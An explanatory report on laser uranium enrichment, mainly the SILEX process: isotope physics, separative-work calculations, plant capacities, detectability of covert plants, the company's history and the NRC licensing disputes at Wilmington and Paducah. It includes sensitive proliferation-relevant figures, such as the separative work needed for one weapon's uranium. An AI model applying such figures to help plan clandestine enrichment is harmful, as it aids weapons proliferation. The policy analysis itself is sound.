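# Laser uranium enrichment, detectability and the comparison with AI training compute

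## Why uranium enrichment is a point of control

Uranium enrichment raises the share of the isotope uranium-235 in uranium. Most of the world's power reactors run on enriched uranium, and several states have used the same process to make the explosive material for nuclear weapons. Governments therefore watch enrichment plants closely and restrict trade in the equipment. Almost all plants today use gas centrifuges, which are fast-spinning cylinders. In November 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed a plant in Paducah, Kentucky, that would use tuned lasers instead. It could become the first commercial laser enrichment plant, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC issues licence for world's first commercial laser enrichment plant* (2026). The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The Double-Edged Sword of Laser Enrichment* describes the concern that laser plants, being smaller, may be easier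 to hide.

### Isotopes and enrichment levels

Isotopes are versions of one element whose atoms differ only in their number of neutrons. Natural uranium is about 99.3% uranium-238 and 0.7% uranium-235. When a neutron strikes a U-235 nucleus, the nucleus tends to split, releasing energy and two or three neutrons, which can split other U-235 nuclei. U-238 mostly absorbs neutrons without splitting, so too much of it stifles the chain reaction. The two isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so they are hard to separate. Every process so far has relied, directly or indirectly, on the 1.27% difference in their mass, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment*.

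The most common reactors, which are cooled with ordinary water, need fuel with 3-5% U-235, though a few designs, such as Canada's Candu, run on natural uranium. Weapon designers want 90% or more to keep the device small. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the critical mass, the amount of material needed to sustain a chain reaction, grows as enrichment falls, until the device is too bulky to deliver. The physicist John Holdren, in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs* (2026), puts the theoretical minimum for a uranium explosive near 20% and calls a weapon at that level hardly practical. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, classifies uranium below 20% as low-enriched and uranium above that as highly enriched. This threshold is partly a convention, since Friess, Kütt and colleagues write in *Global stocks and production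 of fissile materials, 2024* that material above 10% could in theory make a practical weapon.

The same process can produce uranium at any of these levels. An enrichment device splits uranium into two streams, one slightly richer in U-235 and one slightly poorer, and operators reach higher levels by repeating the step. Making reactor fuel also completes much more of the work of making weapon material than the percentages suggest. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, seven are U-235. If no U-235 is lost, reaching 5% means discarding about 860 atoms of U-238, and going on to 93% means discarding only about 130 more. Allowing for losses, Holdren calculates that 71% of the work of making weapon-grade uranium is complete when the material reaches 5%.

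### The separative work unit

Separative work units (SWU) measure that work. The number of SWU needed depends on how much material goes in and comes out, and on the concentration of U-235 in the starting material (the feed), the enriched product and the leftover waste (the tails). SWU are expressed in kilograms, which misleads people because they measure neither the weight of uranium nor energy.

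The definition rests on a "value function" that Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008), in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, credit to the physicist Paul Dirac. For a mixture in which U-235 makes up a fraction x,

V(x) = (2x − 1) ln[x / (1 − x)].

The function is zero for a half-and-half mixture and grows as the mixture approaches purity in either isotope. The separative work in a task is the total value of what comes out minus the value of what went in:

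SWU = P·V(product) + T·V(tails) − F·V(feed),

where P, T and F are the masses in kilograms.

A teaching example from the World Nuclear University (2025) shows how to calculate the work needed to enrich roughly a year's fuel for a large reactor. The plant turns 140 tonnes of natural uranium at 0.711% U-235 into 20 tonnes of fuel material at 3.75% and 120 tonnes of tails at 0.2%. About 1 tonne of U-235 enters, and 0.75 tonnes leave in the product and 0.24 in the tails, which balances to within rounding. The value function is 3.00 for the product, 6.19 for the tails and 4.87 for the feed. With masses in kilograms, the work is 20,000 × 3.00 + 120,000 × 6.19 − 140,000 × 4.87, or about 121,000 SWU, which the university rounds to 120,000.

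That calculation doesn't depend on the enrichment method, so a centrifuge plant and a laser plant that turn the same feed into the same product and tails do the same number of SWU. They differ in the electricity, floor space and money they use per SWU. The operator can choose how much U-235 to leave in the tails. According to the World Nuclear Association, producing a kilogram of uranium enriched to 5% takes 7.9 SWU and 10.4 kg of natural uranium if the tails hold 0.25% U-235, or 8.9 SWU and 9.4 kg if they hold 0.20%. When uranium is expensive, operators do more separation to save feed. The choice of tails level is one reason why published figures for the same reactor differ by about a fifth.

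### How large a plant has to be

Holdren estimates that a 1,000-megawatt reactor using fuel enriched to 5% needs about 146,000 SWU a year. Enriching the uranium for one weapon takes about 10,000 SWU for the simplest design and perhaps half that for a more efficient one. A plant that can fuel one such reactor could therefore, in principle, enrich enough uranium for 15 to 30 weapons a year.

Commercial plants each serve many reactors, and they are growing. An extension to the French company Orano's Georges Besse II plant at Tricastin will raise its capacity from 7.5 to 10 million SWU a year, with production from the new part expected in 2028 (International Panel on Fissile Materials, *Plans to expand the enrichment capacity*, 2026).

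| Task or plant | SWU (plants and reactor: per year) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium for one weapon | 5,000–10,000 | Holdren |
| Kahuta, Pakistan (military) | 30,000–45,000 | Friess and colleagues |
| All Iranian plants before the June 2025 strikes | 60,000–100,000 | Holdren |
| Fuel for one large reactor | 146,000 | Holdren |
| Eunice, New Mexico (commercial) | 4,650,000 | International Panel on Fissile Materials |
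| Georges Besse II, France (commercial) | 7,500,000 | International Panel on Fissile Materials |
| Novouralsk, Russia (commercial) | 13,300,000 | Friess and colleagues |

By Holdren's figures, Iran's whole enrichment industry could not have fuelled the country's one power reactor, but even at the lower estimate of its capacity, it could in theory have enriched enough uranium for about six of the simplest weapons a year.

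A plant that supplies a few weapons a year is small next to a commercial one, whatever enrichment technology it uses. Pakistan's centrifuge plant at Kahuta has well under a hundredth of the capacity of Georges Besse II, a commercial plant in France. The United States built its Cold War plants on an industrial scale because it wanted thousands of weapons, and it still owns 481 tonnes of highly enriched uranium.

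### From diffusion to centrifuges

Those American plants used gaseous diffusion, a wartime invention. Compressors push uranium hexafluoride gas against porous barriers, and the slightly lighter molecules that contain U-235 pass through slightly more often. Each pass changes the ratio of the two isotopes only a little. Wood and colleagues put this change, called the separation factor, at no more than 1.004 for diffusion. The gas has to go through about 1,400 stages to become reactor fuel, and each stage needs a compressor. The World Nuclear Association cites an estimate that enrichment used 7% of all US electricity at the height of the Cold War. The old diffusion plant at Tricastin used most of the output of a four-reactor power station.

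A centrifuge spins the same gas so fast that the heavier molecules move towards the wall, leaving the gas near the axis richer in U-235. Its separation factor is typically 1.2 to 1.5, so the gas needs far fewer passes than in diffusion. The World Nuclear Association estimates that centrifuges use about 50 kilowatt-hours per SWU, against 2,500 for diffusion, while Holdren puts the centrifuge figure at 100 to 150. Orano gives the power demand of its two Tricastin plants as 50 megawatts for centrifuges and 2,500 for diffusion. At 7.5 million SWU a year, 50 megawatts is just under 60 kilowatt-hours per SWU, which is closer to the World Nuclear Association's estimate. The big French diffusion plant closed in 2012 and the last American one in 2013. Friess and colleagues still list one operating diffusion plant, at Heping in China, which they class as dual-use.

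It is less clear how much floor area changed. The Norwegian defence research institute FFI (2008) says that centrifuges take up less space, and Orano says that its new buildings are half as high as the old ones and need no river water for cooling. But Wood and colleagues report a typical power draw of 10,000 watts per square metre in a diffusion plant and 160 in a centrifuge plant. That sixtyfold drop is close to the fiftyfold drop in electricity per SWU. If both figures are roughly right, the floor area per SWU barely changed, and commercial centrifuge plants still cover tens of thousands of square metres. The larger changes were in electricity use and the minimum practical size of a plant. Diffusion made sense only on a giant scale, whereas centrifuges are economical in much smaller plants, which owners can extend gradually.

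### Enrichment as a chokepoint

A chokepoint is a step that every route to a dangerous capability must include and that few actors can perform, so controlling the step controls the capability. Uranium enrichment comes close to meeting this definition. Wood and colleagues call the production of fissile material, which can sustain an explosive chain reaction, the most difficult step in building a nuclear weapon. A state can produce this material by enriching uranium, or by making plutonium in a reactor and chemically extracting it from the spent fuel, so enrichment is a chokepoint only on the uranium route. Holdren considers plutonium extraction more demanding, more dangerous and harder to conceal than enrichment, which helps explain why worries about secret programmes centre on uranium.

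Uranium enrichment mostly meets the "few actors" half of the definition. Friess and colleagues list significant enrichment facilities, some of them idle, in fourteen states, and four companies own nearly all the commercial capacity. But the number of actors can rise, as it did when centrifuge technology spread from the Netherlands to Pakistan and then to Libya, Iran and North Korea. A state might also obtain material that someone else has enriched. The world holds about 1,240 tonnes of highly enriched uranium, and Israel may have illicitly acquired some 300 kg from the United States by 1965. Governments also can't simply shut enrichment down, because reactors depend on it. NTI reports that American reactors use about 13 million SWU a year and that plants in the United States supply only 4.8 million.

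Enrichment is subject to both safeguards and export controls. Safeguards are the IAEA's accounting and inspection of nuclear material and plants. In most states without nuclear weapons, the agency tries to detect the diversion of declared material, undeclared production at declared plants, and undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country (IAEA, 2022). Inspectors have no power to stop a state, so safeguards rely on the risk of early detection to deter it, and the agency concedes that absolute assurance is impossible. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* notes that the five nuclear-weapon states in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, including the United States, accept safeguards only under voluntary agreements, at selected facilities, while India, Israel and Pakistan accept them on specified items. Export controls apply earlier, when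 goods are sold. Two groups of supplier states, the Zangger Committee and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, keep lists of nuclear goods that members should export only if the buyer accepts safeguards on the material involved. The Nuclear Suppliers Group has a second list for equipment with both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses.

### Small, quiet and undetectable

Inspectors can count the uranium in a plant they know about, but they have to find an undeclared plant first. People who argue about how likely that is often conflate three properties. The footprint of an activity is its physical scale, such as floor area, power use and equipment. A signature is an observable trace it leaves, such as heat, demand on the electricity grid, emissions or purchases. Detectability is the chance that an outside observer with given means notices an undeclared activity in time to act. Analysts can estimate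 footprint and signatures from the plant alone, but detectability also depends on who is looking, what means they have and how much warning they need.

"Small" describes an enrichment plant's footprint, "quiet" its signatures, and "undetectable" whether it can be found. A small plant isn't necessarily quiet, and even a quiet one may be detectable. For example, a diffusion plant using 2,500 kilowatt-hours per SWU, with only enough capacity for one simple weapon a year, would be small by commercial standards but would draw nearly 3 megawatts continuously, which is a fairly strong signature. Centrifuges would need about a fiftieth of that power, and those who argue that lasers add little new danger start from the fact that centrifuges are already quiet.

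Enrichment plants that are hard to detect can still be discovered. Wood and colleagues recount that Iran had worked on centrifuges in secret for more than 15 years before non-government sources exposed the programme in August 2002. That was late, but Iran was still building its two plants and did not test a full set of linked centrifuges until 2006. Iraq's secret programme instead relied mainly on electromagnetic separation, which the World Nuclear Association says uses about ten times as much energy as diffusion. IAEA inspectors still did not uncover it until mid-1991, after the Gulf War.

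## How lasers separate uranium isotopes, and how SILEX developed

Diffusion plants and centrifuges act on all uranium molecules alike and rely on the lighter ones responding slightly differently. A laser can instead act on one isotope and leave the other nearly untouched. Governments and companies have spent decades trying to build a working plant on this principle. SILEX (Separation of Isotopes by Laser Excitation) is the process closest to commercial use. The Australian company Silex Systems invented it in the 1990s, and Global Laser Enrichment (GLE) plans to use it at Paducah.

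### The isotope shift

Atoms and molecules absorb only certain colours of light (including infrared), those whose energy matches the gap between two of their energy levels. A U-238 nucleus has three more neutrons than a U-235 nucleus, which makes it slightly heavier and larger and shifts the energy levels of the surrounding electrons by a tiny amount. In a molecule, the atoms also vibrate like weights joined by springs, and a heavier uranium atom makes some of the vibrations slightly slower. Both effects make the two isotopes absorb slightly different colours, a difference physicists call the isotope shift.

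A lamp emits far too broad a mix of colours to exploit such a small difference. A laser can produce light in a band so narrow that one isotope absorbs it and the other mostly does not. The selectivity depends on the process, and accounts of SILEX differ. Silex Systems' own page, *SILEX Uranium Enrichment Technology*, calls the excitation "highly selective", while *SILEX*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the laser interacts only "slightly more" with U-235 than with U-238.

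Laser enrichment could also make it easier to reuse uranium recovered from spent reactor fuel. This uranium contains U-232 and U-236, which cause problems in new fuel. Both are lighter than U-238, so a centrifuge tends to concentrate them along with the U-235. In theory, a laser tuned to U-235 would not select them, though the World Nuclear Association notes that developers have yet to demonstrate this with recovered uranium.

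A molecule that has absorbed laser light is still mixed with the others, and it soon loses its extra energy, sometimes to a neighbour containing the wrong isotope. Every laser process therefore needs a way to turn the brief difference in energy into one that equipment can use to separate the isotopes.

### Ionising, breaking and keeping apart

Atomic vapour laser isotope separation (AVLIS) works on a vapour of uranium metal. A laser gives the U-235 atoms enough energy to lose an electron, which leaves them positively charged. A negatively charged plate then attracts and collects them, but not the U-238 atoms, which stay neutral. The rest of the enrichment industry handles uranium hexafluoride, not metal, so an AVLIS plant fits less easily into the existing fuel supply. The United States and France both ran large AVLIS programmes and abandoned them.

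Molecular laser isotope separation (MLIS) starts from uranium hexafluoride, in which six fluorine atoms surround each uranium atom. The laser breaks one fluorine atom off molecules that contain U-235, leaving a solid that settles out of the gas. The operator has to turn this solid back into gas before the uranium can go through another pass. Some writers use "MLIS" for any laser method that works on molecules, including SILEX, but here it means only methods that break them.

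Condensation repression also uses uranium hexafluoride but leaves the molecules whole. When a gas cools, its molecules tend to clump together or stick to cold surfaces. A molecule that has just absorbed light is less likely to do this because it has extra energy. The U-235 molecules therefore tend to stay apart while more of the others condense, so the equipment can draw off gas that is richer in U-235. Exciting a molecule takes much less energy than breaking it, and the product is still uranium hexafluoride, so it can go through the process again.

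### What outsiders know about SILEX

Silex Systems says publicly that its process uses uranium hexafluoride and that the laser excites the molecules containing U-235. It says little about what happens next. In June 2001 the US government classified "certain elements" of the process, according to a Federal Register notice (2001) that did not identify them. The owners did not contest the decision, according to Secrecy News' *DOE Classifies Privately Held Info* (2001). CSIS says that details of the laser's wavelengths, the timing of its pulses, the shape of the separator and the flow of the gas remain secret.

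Outsiders have therefore had to infer the mechanism, and they have not always agreed. Holton (2012), in *Laser uranium enrichment plant licensed by US NRC*, reported a belief that SILEX breaks the molecules, as in MLIS. More recently, the journalist Matthew Wald wrote in *Will Laser Enrichment Be the Future of Nuclear Fuel?* that GLE would not describe the mechanism but that published sources hint at suppressed condensation. CSIS does not name a mechanism, but it says the laser subtly changes how the isotopes behave in the flowing gas, which fits condensation repression much better than molecules turning into a solid. Condensation repression is more likely, but the evidence for it consists of hints and descriptions by people outside the project.

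### Why the separation factor matters

Successive passes compound, so n passes with a separation factor of α multiply the ratio of U-235 to U-238 by αⁿ. Natural uranium has one atom of U-235 for about every 140 of U-238. Reactor fuel at 4% has one for every 24, so the ratio has to grow about 5.8 times. The number of passes needed is

n = ln 5.8 / ln α.

According to Holton, Silex Systems claims that its process raises the concentration of U-235 by a factor of 2 to 20, compared with 1.3 for a centrifuge. The exact figure is classified. The table shows how many passes the formula gives for this range and for the older methods, rounded up to whole passes for centrifuges and SILEX. It also lists the World Nuclear Association's stage counts for real plants.

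| Process | Separation factor | Passes from natural uranium to 4%, by the formula | Stages in a real plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaseous diffusion | 1.004 | about 440 | about 1,400 |
| Centrifuge | 1.3 | 7 | 10–20 |
| SILEX, low end of the company's claim | 2 | 3 | not public |
| SILEX, high end of the company's claim | 20 | 1 | not public |

Real plants need more stages than the formula gives, because they also strip U-235 out of the tails and because only part of each stage's separation goes into enriching one stream, while the rest depletes the other. A larger separation factor still reduces the number of stages needed.

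The claim is the company's own, and secrecy prevents outsiders from checking it. The range is also too wide to reveal much about a plant. At a factor of 2, SILEX would save some stages compared with a good centrifuge, while at 20, a single pass would enrich natural uranium beyond the level that ordinary reactors use. CSIS says that each pass gives "only a modest increase", which is hard to reconcile with the upper part of the range, although it acknowledges that a SILEX stage may outperform a typical centrifuge.

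A high factor alone doesn't make a plant small either, because the separative work a device can do also depends on how much uranium passes through it and how much of the U-235 the laser catches. If each device enriched little gas, the plant would need many side by side, even if it needed few in series. Silex Systems claims higher throughput than older methods, and Wald writes that a laser unit handles more material than a centrifuge, but neither gives a figure.

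### From Sydney to an American licensee

Michael Goldsworthy and Horst Struve invented SILEX at Lucas Heights in Sydney. Their company, Silex Systems, began developing it for uranium in 1992, according to the Federal Register notice. In 1996 USEC, which ran the American diffusion plants, bought the rights to evaluate and develop the process. USEC paid as the research advanced, and Carts-Powell (2000) reported that one completed milestone would bring Silex Systems $2.5 million that February and another $250,000 in the spring.

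An American company working on an Australian invention needed permission to share secret information between the two countries. President Clinton (1999) explained in *Message to the Congress Transmitting the Australia-United States Peaceful Nuclear Technology Transfer* that a 1979 treaty covered peaceful nuclear trade between them but did not allow transfers of sensitive enrichment technology. The two governments therefore signed a separate treaty for this one process on 28 October 1999.

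That treaty, the *Agreement for Cooperation Between Australia and the United States of America*, bars both sides from using the shared technology, or any material made with it, for weapons or any other military purpose. Both governments must consent before uranium is enriched to 20% or more, and building an enrichment plant in Australia would require amending the treaty. The United States may export the low-enriched product only to destinations on an agreed list, which originally named Canada, Egypt, the Euratom countries of Europe, Japan, South Korea and Switzerland. Clinton acknowledged that SILEX could not supply US nuclear weapons or naval reactors, so the Energy Department would have to make sure that another enrichment technology was available for them.

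Silex Systems dates the agreement to May 2000. That may be when it took effect, since the text required an exchange of diplomatic notes after signing. If so, its 30-year term will end in May 2030, the year GLE hopes to start commercial production. The governments can extend the agreement, and even if it ends, its main restrictions will apply for as long as the equipment, material or secret data remains in either country.

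In late 1999 USEC began comparing SILEX with American and foreign centrifuges, and in April 2003 it announced that it was ending its funding of SILEX to concentrate on its own centrifuge (USEC, 2003). The decision is weaker evidence against SILEX than it might seem, because USEC also largely halted the centrifuge project in 2009 for lack of finance.

General Electric (GE) took over the exclusive rights to SILEX in 2006. *Silex And GE Sign Agreement On Third Generation Enrichment Technology* (Dalton, 2006) reported a phased plan to build a test loop, then a pilot plant and possibly a full commercial facility. GE paid $20 million upfront and promised royalties of 7-12%. The company GLE was formed in 2007 to carry out the plan. In 2008 the Canadian uranium producer Cameco paid $124 million for 24% of GLE, leaving GE with 51% and the Japanese company Hitachi with 25%.

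GLE obtained a licence for a plant at Wilmington, North Carolina, in 2012 but never built it. The Fukushima accident of 2011 had reduced demand for reactor fuel. According to the World Nuclear Association, the spot price of enrichment fell from $160 per SWU in 2010 to $60 in March 2016. In April 2016, GE and Hitachi announced that they wanted to leave GLE.

Finding new owners took almost five years. In 2019 Silex Systems and Cameco agreed to buy the departing partners' 76% of GLE for $20 million, with payment deferred. That price implies a value of about $26 million for all of GLE, a twentieth of the roughly $517 million implied by the price Cameco paid in 2008, although the buyers also took on the cost of finishing a prototype. The takeover closed in early 2021. Silex Systems now owns 51% of GLE and Cameco 49%. According to Cameco's *Global Laser Enrichment*, Cameco leads on the commercial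 side and has an option to raise its share to 75%, which would give it control.

### The 2025 demonstration and the plan for Paducah

GLE kept its test loop running in Wilmington through the change of owners. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) says the work there has grown from bench-scale operations to an industrial-sized separator. In 2025 GLE used the loop for a large-scale demonstration. GLE's chief executive, Stephen Long, referred to five months of enrichment activities in World Nuclear News' *GLE completes landmark laser technology demonstration*.

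The demonstration brought SILEX to Technology Readiness Level 6 in October 2025, which roughly means that a large prototype has worked in realistic conditions. The US Energy Department uses the nine-level scale to judge how close a technology is to routine use. Silex Systems' *Global Laser Enrichment* says that a technology company, which it does not name, independently validated the result. The validation matters because reaching Level 6 triggered a $5 million payment from GLE to Silex Systems.

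GLE is still working towards Level 7, which Silex Systems says involves showing that full-scale production equipment can match commercial performance, so CSIS's description of the technology as demonstrated at industrial scale is slightly overstated. The result supports the claim that SILEX can enrich uranium in a large prototype, but it is much weaker evidence that a plant could do so cheaply and reliably for years. CSIS notes that independent verification of GLE's claims about energy use and flexibility remains limited, and Wald calls laser separation "commercially unproven".

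GLE's first product at Paducah would be natural-grade uranium, recovered from the waste, or tails, of the old diffusion plant. Diffusion was expensive to run and natural uranium was plentiful, so the operators often left much of the U-235 behind. Under an agreement first signed in 2016, GLE can buy more than 200,000 tonnes of these tails from the Energy Department. It expects them to yield about 70,000 tonnes of natural-grade material over the plant's life. According to Silex Systems, the yearly output would match that of a mine producing up to 5 million pounds of uranium oxide, enough to rank among today's ten largest. GLE could later add equipment to make reactor fuel.

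This is a fairly easy first task for the technology. The tails contain 0.25% to 0.5% U-235, so bringing them up to 0.7% means raising the isotope ratio by a factor of only 1.4 to 2.8. Outsiders could not infer from success at this task whether the high end of the claimed separation factor is real. The task does suit a new process commercially, because the feed is cheap waste already in the right chemical form. Wald also points out that operators can switch lasers on and off, whereas centrifuges have to keep running even when demand is weak.

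In September 2026 Cameco agreed to buy everything the plant produces. World Nuclear News' *Cameco in offtake agreement for US laser enrichment plant* (2026) reports that GLE will receive the average price Cameco gets under its long-term contracts, less selling costs. The deal means GLE won't need to build a sales force, and it may help GLE raise money. It is weaker evidence of demand than a contract with a power company would be, since Cameco owns nearly half of GLE.

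GLE has its licence for Paducah and has begun preparing the site, but its owners have not yet made the final investment decision that would commit the money to build. Mercer (2026), in *NRC Licenses First New Laser Uranium Enrichment Plant in Nearly 15 Years*, puts the cost at $1.76 billion and the target for commercial production at 2030. That leaves about four years to prove full-scale equipment, raise the money and build the plant. A delay would not be surprising, since SILEX has taken 34 years to get this far and two large backers have withdrawn.

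### Other companies

Silex Systems says that none of GLE's competitors operates laser enrichment on a comparable scale. ASP Isotopes, which Wald describes as a South African firm, is developing a laser system for uranium and other elements. It has an agreement with TerraPower, an American company building a reactor that needs fuel enriched well above the usual level. Another process, CRISLA, openly relies on condensation repression. The World Nuclear Association says it is at an early stage and names its developer as NeuTrek, which aimed to build a pilot plant in the United States. LIS Technologies, an American company, later took up CRISLA.

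## The 2012 licence, the petition against it and the 2026 licence

Anyone who wants to build a uranium enrichment plant in the United States needs a licence from the NRC, an independent agency headed by five commissioners. Under the Atomic Energy Act, the NRC can issue a licence only if it finds that doing so would not be "inimical to the common defense and security" or to public health and safety. It has made this finding for two SILEX plants, at Wilmington in 2012 and at Paducah in 2026. Critics wanted the NRC to also consider whether a successful laser plant in America would help other countries acquire nuclear weapons.

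### The Wilmington licence

The NRC received the application for Wilmington on 26 June 2009, according to its *Notice of Receipt of Application for License* (2010). The applicant was GE-Hitachi Global Laser Enrichment, GLE's name while GE and Hitachi owned most of it. NRC staff then carried out a safety and security review and an environmental review. The safety and security review of an enrichment plant includes accidental chain reactions, chemical hazards, accounting for nuclear material, physical security, emergency plans and the protection of classified technology, according to *Global Laser Enrichment LLC's Answer Opposing Kentucky Recources Council, Inc.'s Request* (Roma, Hughes and Stephens, 2026), a filing by GLE's lawyers in the later Paducah case. The environmental review for Wilmington ended in February 2012 with the final version of the NRC's *Environmental Impact Statement for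 the Proposed GE-Hitachi Global Laser Enrichment, LLC Facility*.

The case then went to the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board, whose judges hear licensing cases for the NRC. The board authorised the licence on 19 September 2012 and NRC staff issued it on 25 September, as the NRC's chairman, Macfarlane (2012), recorded in a letter. The process took 39 months.

The licence let GLE enrich uranium to at most 8% U-235, in a plant planned for 6 million SWU a year. That capacity would fuel about 40 large reactors, by Holdren's figures. Most reactors today use uranium enriched to less than 8%. By the formula for separative work, enriching uranium to 8% takes nearly 80% of the work needed to make weapon-grade uranium, compared with about 70% for enriching it to 5%.

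### What the physicists asked for

When the NRC issued the licence, it had been considering a petition to change its rules for almost two years. Francis Slakey had filed the petition on 10 November 2010 for the American Physical Society (APS). The proposed one-sentence rule would have required every applicant for a licence to enrich uranium, or to extract plutonium from spent fuel, to include an assessment of the proliferation risks that building and running the plant might pose. It set no standard for a plant to meet and did not oblige the NRC to refuse a licence if the assessment was unfavourable.

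*Nuclear Proliferation Assessment in Licensing Process for Enrichment or Reprocessing Facilities* (2013), the NRC's formal reply to the petition, summarises the society's reasoning. An APS study group had reported in February 2010 that some new nuclear technologies, such as laser enrichment, could be "game changers" because they would be smaller, more efficient, harder to detect and perhaps cheaper than existing ones. The society argued in its petition that a licence application scatters the facts relevant to proliferation over many chapters and that nobody then puts them together. The NRC could therefore overlook basic questions about whether someone could easily alter the design to divert nuclear material, whether someone could build and run such a plant undetected, and whether the technology needs unusual components whose purchase would reveal a plant. The society also argued that commercial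 success might in itself interest states that want weapons.

The NRC invited comments on the petition and received them from 2,389 people and groups. Most sent copies of the same supportive email, so the total reflects the campaign's organisation more than informed opinion. Of the 52 individual letters, 50 supported the petition. The two opposing it came from a nuclear industry representative and a private individual.

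A later letter carried more expert weight. Thomasson (2012), in *Nuclear Proliferation Assessment Needed Before Laser Enrichment Licensing*, wrote to the NRC on 28 August 2012, three weeks before the board's decision. The 18 co-signatories included the Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel, James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment and Peter Bradford, a former NRC commissioner. The signatories asked the NRC to obtain a proliferation assessment before deciding on Wilmington, and they supported the APS petition.

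The letter contains little analysis of its own, and many of the signatories had already backed the petition. But it makes two points that the NRC could not easily dismiss. The first is that the agency's own training centre had warned in a 2008 manual of "extra proliferation concerns" with lasers, because of their small scale and because each pass separates the isotopes so strongly. The second is that the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, had concluded in March 2012 that the NRC had the authority to require proliferation assessments from applicants. The agency could still choose not to require them, but it would have trouble arguing that the law prevented it from doing so.

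Macfarlane replied on 2 October, a week after the licence was issued. In two short paragraphs, she gave the dates of the decisions and said that the staff were still reviewing the petition, but she did not discuss the risk.

### Who should judge proliferation

The NRC denied the petition in a decision dated 31 May 2013 and published on 6 June. It argued first that companies can't see intelligence about which governments or groups are trying to obtain enrichment technology, so such an assessment by a company would be of little use to the agency.

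That is a fair point about who wants the technology, but it does not answer the petition's three questions well. They concern the technology itself: how easily someone could alter it, how visible a plant would be and what parts it needs. The company that designed the equipment probably knows more about these things than anyone else. GLE had carried out a private assessment but did not include it in its application, and the NRC did not consider it. The petition also suggested that NRC staff could review each company's assessment with other federal agencies, which could have supplied the intelligence that the company lacked.

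The NRC also argued that a case about one domestic plant was not the place to settle national nonproliferation policy. The President and Congress set that policy, and the State Department leads the agencies that carry it out. These agencies have the intelligence and deal with foreign governments. Some of the petition's supporters replied that the United States had restrained its own nuclear industry before to set an example abroad, when it deferred the commercial use of plutonium fuel in 1976. The NRC answered that a president had made that choice, not a licensing agency.

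Another supporter pointed out that the Energy Department had assessed the proliferation effects of some of its own domestic projects. A 1999 study of how to treat one kind of spent fuel, for example, weighed three technical factors and four policy factors. This helps the petition's case by showing that the government can publicly assess what a plant at home might encourage abroad. It also helps the NRC's case, because the work was done by an executive agency, as the NRC thinks it should be. But the Energy Department was studying its own project, and the NRC cited no rule that would make any agency do the same when a private company applies to build an enrichment plant.

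### The 1999 assessment

The NRC said the executive branch had considered the proliferation risks of SILEX well before GLE applied for a licence. The 1999 treaty that let the technology come from Australia fell under section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act, which requires a Nuclear Proliferation Assessment Statement for each such agreement. The State Department prepared the statement, and the NRC took part.

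The law requires these statements to address a narrower question than the one the petitioners raised. According to the NRC, a section 123 statement shows that the agreement meets the Act's requirements. It concentrates on whether safeguards and other controls are adequate and whether the partner country will use American help only for peaceful purposes. The partner was Australia, a close ally, while the petitioners were worried that countries outside the agreement might develop the same technology after seeing it succeed. Elsewhere in the same decision, the NRC acknowledged that the statement does not address the NRC's domestic licensing.

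The assessment was also made early, in 1999, when USEC had only begun to compare SILEX with centrifuges and nobody had shown that the process could work in a large plant. It was 13 years old when the NRC licensed Wilmington and 27 years old when the NRC licensed Paducah.

A process invented in the United States would not need a section 123 statement. The inventor normally has to report it to the Energy Department, which decides what to classify. The NRC was confident that this step dealt with the proliferation risk. But the officials who classify a process decide how much of it to keep secret, and they need not ask whether a commercial plant using it would be a good idea. The NRC's denial is fairly convincing on who should assess proliferation, but much less so on whether anyone had assessed the risk the petitioners described.

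### What security rules protect

The NRC's broadest claim was that its existing rules, which it called a "tapestry of protection", were enough. The rules cover guards and barriers, background checks, computer security, accounting for nuclear material and the licensing of exports. NRC staff inspect each enrichment company's protection of classified information every year, and the companies had volunteered to follow additional measures written by their trade association.

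The rules offer substantial protection against theft, which is a real danger. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from his employer, Urenco, in the Netherlands. The rules also cover misuse of the plant. The NRC conceded that an operator could in theory change its equipment to enrich beyond the licensed limit, but said that NRC inspectors check for this. In 2013, however, NRC staff and the Energy Department were still trying to establish whether the IAEA could carry out meaningful inspections at a laser plant without seeing classified equipment.

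None of these rules applies to a country that develops the process itself. The petition said that success might encourage others, and the NRC replied that whether a licence shows a technology to be feasible or profitable "is not a consideration in the NRC licensing process". Guards and clearances can keep design details secret, but not the fact that a company has built a laser plant and is selling its output. That news would be public, and it could be very useful to a government wondering whether a laser programme would be a waste of money.

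The NRC accepted that if it refused a licence, the technology might go to another country for development, perhaps out of reach of American controls. It said that it did not take this into account either. A licensing review therefore leaves out the main international risks of approving a laser plant and also an international risk of refusing one.

How much a licence encourages others is uncertain. The NRC argued that a foreign government's decision also depends on its political will, technical skill, money and treaty obligations, so an American licence would not necessarily lead others to follow. This is plausible, but the agency offered no evidence on the size of the effect. Some of the petition's supporters also made arguments that weaken the case against the licence. One wrote that even an inefficient pilot plant can pose a serious risk, so it matters whether a process works, not whether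 it makes money. Another thought GLE's test loop, followed by a move to a larger plant, would signal clearly that the technology works. If they were right, some of the signal came from the test loop, which could run without a licence for a commercial plant. The licence could add the chance of visible commercial success, which Wilmington never achieved.

The NRC also said that it knew of no enrichment technology too small or too efficient to detect, which is hard to reconcile with its own training manual. Its evidence was the size of the Wilmington plant. But a plant making enough uranium for one or two simple weapons a year would need only a few thousandths of Wilmington's capacity, so the size of the commercial plant is weak evidence that a secret one could be detected. One commenter had suggested comparing the risks of laser enrichment with those of diffusion and centrifuges, which would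 have been more useful. The NRC declined, saying that its rules adequately cover every type of enrichment plant.

### From Wilmington to Paducah

GLE gave up the unused Wilmington licence on 5 January 2021 as part of the change of ownership, according to the NRC, so it had to apply again for Paducah. It submitted an environmental report in December 2024 and the rest of the application on 27 June 2025.

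World Nuclear News' *Regulatory milestone for US laser enrichment plant* (2026) reported in October that the NRC staff's final environmental statement recommended a licence and that Silex Systems expected one in early 2027. The NRC issued the licence on 30 November 2026. The NRC (2026) says its review took 16 months, two months less than planned, counting from 4 August 2025, when it accepted the application.

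| | Wilmington | Paducah |
|---|---|---|
| Application received | 26 June 2009 | 27 June 2025 (final part) |
| Licence issued | 25 September 2012 | 30 November 2026 |
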